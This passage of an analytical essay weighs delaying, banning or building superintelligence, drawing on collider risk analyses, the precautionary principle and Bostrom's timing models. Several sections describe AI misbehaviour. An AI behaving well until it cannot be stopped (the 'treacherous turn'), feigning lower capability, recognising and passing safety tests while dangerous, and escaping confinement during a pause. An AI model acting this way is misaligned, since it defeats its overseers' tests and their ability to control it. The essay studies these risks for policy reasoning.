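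Ord and colleagues' main examples are particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk from an American collider at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 per cent chance of an error somewhere. It did turn out to have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed when the collider had been running for five years. The analysis treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been around to notice if it had been destroyed.

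Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year. An argument can be flawed and still reach the right conclusion, so the formula's result depends heavily on the second guess, the 5 per cent. If reviewers had put it at one in 10,000, the overall risk would have been about two in a million. Physicists had good reason to choose a low number, because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. AI developers have no such record for superintelligence, so they can neither rule out 5 per cent nor justify it.

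Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty is more likely to raise a very low risk estimate than to lower it. If the calculated risk is one in a million, almost any other value would be higher. They add that a second, independent argument reduces the problem. If each argument has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the overall risk in the example falls to about one in 170,000.

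The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used this approach for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate. If that was wrong, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge, so similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have become stuck in the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If both arguments were wrong, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Three arguments like these justify considerable but not unlimited confidence. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano has spoken of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>, but no human argument is reliable enough to support such a number.

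### What waiting is worth

Finding better arguments takes time, and time is more valuable before a decision that can't be undone. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for the development of wild land. People who leave a valley alone this year can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but they can't restore it after flooding it. If they expect to learn more in the meantime, they have a reason to wait even if flooding looks worthwhile on present evidence.

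Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new AI system has a 95 per cent chance of being safe and worth 100 points, and a 5 per cent chance of doing serious harm. Delaying it by a year loses 10 points, and the developers then cancel the system if they have found it dangerous.

| | Harm costs 1,000 points and is irreversible | Harm costs 100 points because people can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 45 | 90 |
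| Wait, and always find the danger | 85 | 85 |
| Wait, and find the danger half the time | 60 | 82.5 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 35 | 80 |

Building now has a positive value in both columns, so a simple cost-benefit analysis would favor it. But if the harm is irreversible, waiting a year to do research is better as long as the developers have more than a one-in-five chance of finding the danger. If people could repair the harm, building now would be better even if the research were certain to find the danger.

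This is a good argument for delay when people know what they need to find out. It is harder to apply to unknown unknowns, because nobody can plan a study of something that hasn't occurred to anyone. People will discover some of these dangers anyway, through experience with weaker systems or research on something else. Others may appear only in the system that people are waiting to build, in which case delay gives up 10 points without any benefit.

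### Does precaution forbid every course?

In law, the idea of acting before the evidence is complete is called the precautionary principle. Its weak version applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage. The strong version, as the Cato Institute describes it, drops that restriction and reverses the burden of proof, so anyone who wants to do something has to show that it is safe.

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option. A regulator who blocks a new drug until its maker proves it safe also puts at risk the patients it would have cured. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to offer guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses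 more than missed gains, for example, and they tend to assume that nature is benign.

This objection is serious when applied to superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. A ban would expose them to a risk that nobody has proved acceptable. But Sunstein thinks some precautions are sensible, such as spending money to prevent an unlikely disaster.

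Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that the principle works if it is reserved for "ruin", meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be reversed. Crossing a road is risky, but one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everyone else. They leave vaccines and small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because a failure would stay local. Where ruin is possible, they think the activity must stop until its safety is nearly certain. They compare such an activity to a bet with a small chance of losing everything, because a gambler who keeps making that bet will eventually be ruined. A company that releases a more capable model every few months may be in a similar position.

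For most decisions, limiting the principle in this way answers the objection that it causes paralysis. It works less well for superintelligence, which could cause ruin but might also prevent it, for example by stopping an engineered pandemic. Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as an infinite loss, so no benefit can outweigh any real chance of it. If building and waiting both carry such a chance, the principle forbids both, as Sunstein said it would. Much also depends on who decides that ruin is possible. In 2014, Taleb and colleagues used the principle to demand severe limits on genetically modified crops.

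People can still compare the two chances of ruin. Ord's estimates for every danger except AI add up to about 9 per cent over a century. If that risk is spread evenly, a ten-year delay exposes humanity to about 0.9 per cent of it. Even if a superintelligence would remove all those other dangers at once, the delay would reduce the total risk if it cut Ord's 10 per cent for AI to below about 9. The exact figures are unreliable, but the calculation gives an answer, which the strong principle does not. It also shows that a modest improvement in safety could justify a long delay, if survival were all that counted.

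### Could unknown benefits cancel unknown harms?

If nobody can foresee what a superintelligence would do, it might bring wonderful things that nobody has imagined as well as terrible ones. Perhaps the two cancel out, leaving only the known risks and benefits to consider.

Ord and colleagues use a similar argument themselves. They see no reason to ban dropping pencils out of worry that it could somehow destroy the world, because without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping a pencil seems just as likely to do so. This symmetry doesn't hold for a superintelligence, because people can already describe in general terms how it might cause ruin, even if they can't predict the details.

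Taleb and colleagues give another reason why the two don't cancel. Suppose the outcome of a policy follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and anything below −3 means ruin. The chance of ruin is then 0.13 per cent. If uncertainty doubles the standard deviation, extremely good and extremely bad outcomes become more likely by the same amount, and the chance of ruin rises to 6.7 per cent. The additional good outcomes can't make up for this, because ruin rules out later gains. To bring the chance of ruin back to 0.13 per cent, the average outcome would have to rise from 0 to 3.

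This doesn't settle the question, because benefits might raise the average that much. It does show that uncertainty is itself a reason for caution when one of the possible outcomes is irreversible. A wider range of possible outcomes can increase the danger, though people who doubt AI researchers' forecasts sometimes treat that doubt as a reason to relax.

A delay also postpones most benefits, including those no one has thought of, rather than destroying them. A cure that arrives ten years late still helps everyone who gets the disease after that. But for people who die waiting, the loss is as irreversible as any other.

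### Does the doubt ever end?

If a superintelligence could behave well simply to pass safety tests, waiting for tests to show that it is safe might never end. John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), finds the same difficulty in a debate about God. Some believers say that God may have reasons beyond human understanding for allowing suffering that seems pointless. Critics answer that someone who believed this could not know whether helping an injured child would prevent some greater good.

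Danaher thinks Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* argues in a similar way. Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and shows its real aims only when nobody can stop it. It might also pretend to be less capable than it is. Danaher points out that, by this reasoning, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson might already be biding its time. Either this is absurd, and people should go on trusting careful tests, or it is right, and they should stop all AI research now. He suggests the second view may be more persuasive, because believers can see God's work everywhere, whereas developers would see only how a superintelligence behaves in an artificial box.

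A position between these two is possible because good behaviour can be strong or weak evidence of safety. Suppose developers think a system has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a safe system always passes their test. If a dangerous system would pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass lowers their estimate to 2.4 per cent. If it would pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to 18 per cent, and if it would always pass, they learn nothing. Testing can therefore end the doubt, but only if a deceptive system would find the tests hard to fake. Examining a model's internal workings may provide some of these tests. Evidence about how people built a system can also help. In 2015, such evidence was enough to clear Watson of suspicion.

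Bostrom himself now gives test results a good deal of weight. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models a developer who initially thinks a new system's risk of causing catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, which averages 50 per cent. Bostrom assumes that the system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing catastrophe. Under these assumptions, passing a single test lowers the average risk to about 20 per cent, before any further safety work.

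This answers Danaher's charge by assuming that dangerous systems usually reveal themselves, which the possibility of a treacherous turn puts in doubt. The assumption is reasonable for a system that is dangerous because it is clumsy, but a system that recognised the test and aimed to be released would pass every time. Danaher is right that a general suspicion of all AI is unproductive, but current models often seem able to recognise tests, which makes the suspicion less far-fetched than it was in 2015.

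### Ban it, build it gradually or build it soon

People who accept much of the same evidence reach very different conclusions. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories include Susan Rice, a former American national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

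Andrea Miotti, the head of the campaign group ControlAI, argued for an international ban on superintelligence in the magazine Persuasion in 2026. He sees no technical solution in sight for keeping people in control. He argues that governments could enforce a ban because one company in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch firm, and satellites can see the data centres. He warns that enforcement may be possible for only a few years, because better algorithms and smaller chips could allow superintelligence to be built with equipment that nobody can monitor.

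Miotti compares the ban to nuclear non-proliferation and notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison gives some hope, but several countries have acquired nuclear weapons despite the non-proliferation treaty, and a ban on superintelligence might have to prevent every attempt to build it.

In a reply published in Persuasion that July, a programmer with decades of experience argues that advanced AI is much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. AI might help someone design a deadly virus, but it might also help develop a vaccine against every such virus, and a ban could prevent both. The programmer supports government standards, testing and approval for the more powerful systems, but rejects the idea of runaway self-improvement because nearly all real processes level off.

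They probably do, but not necessarily at a level that people could control. Aircraft stopped getting much faster decades ago, but they are still much faster than birds. The vaccine example is better, though it supports Mateusz's narrow systems at least as well as it supports superintelligence.

Amodei and OpenAI want to keep building, but more slowly, with waiting periods or capability thresholds. This makes sense if people can discover each new model's dangers in time to correct them.

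Bostrom argues for building fairly soon. He compares superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Without it, the average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

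(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If a successful launch gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom's more detailed models are about when to launch, and in many of them the best choice is to delay. In the simplest, people have a one-in-40 chance of dying each year, so waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a successful launch by more than about 2.5 per cent in relative terms. If waiting lowers the risk of failure from 20 to 15 per cent, the chance of success rises from 80 to 85 per cent, a relative improvement of about 6 per cent, so people should wait. If it lowers the risk from 5 to 4 per cent, the relative improvement is only about 1 per cent, so they should launch.

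The one-in-40 figure exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population. At that rate, waiting for the risk to fall from 5 to 4 per cent would be worthwhile after all.

The conclusion also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, and in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he stresses that it leaves out other important factors. If future generations count as well, the loss from extinction is far greater than 40 years per person, and he showed in 2003 that even very long delays could then be justified. The mathematician Olle Häggström interprets Bostrom as favouring acceleration, which he calls "abhorrent". *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble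 for humanity, and warns that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

The disagreement is partly about values and partly about when to do safety research. Bostrom would have developers move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it. He expects safety research to advance fastest during that pause, because researchers would have the real system to study. Amodei and OpenAI also expect to learn from each model before building the next. Miotti and the signatories want the important questions answered before anyone builds the system.

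They therefore disagree most about how people will discover the dangers they haven't thought of. If the dangers show up in systems that people can still stop, a long ban delays both the benefits and the discoveries, but if some appear only in a system already too capable to contain, building it is the wrong way to look for them. Bostrom's plan requires the system to stay confined for the whole pause, while the people studying it don't yet know everything it can do. If it escaped during that time, they could no longer choose when to launch it.
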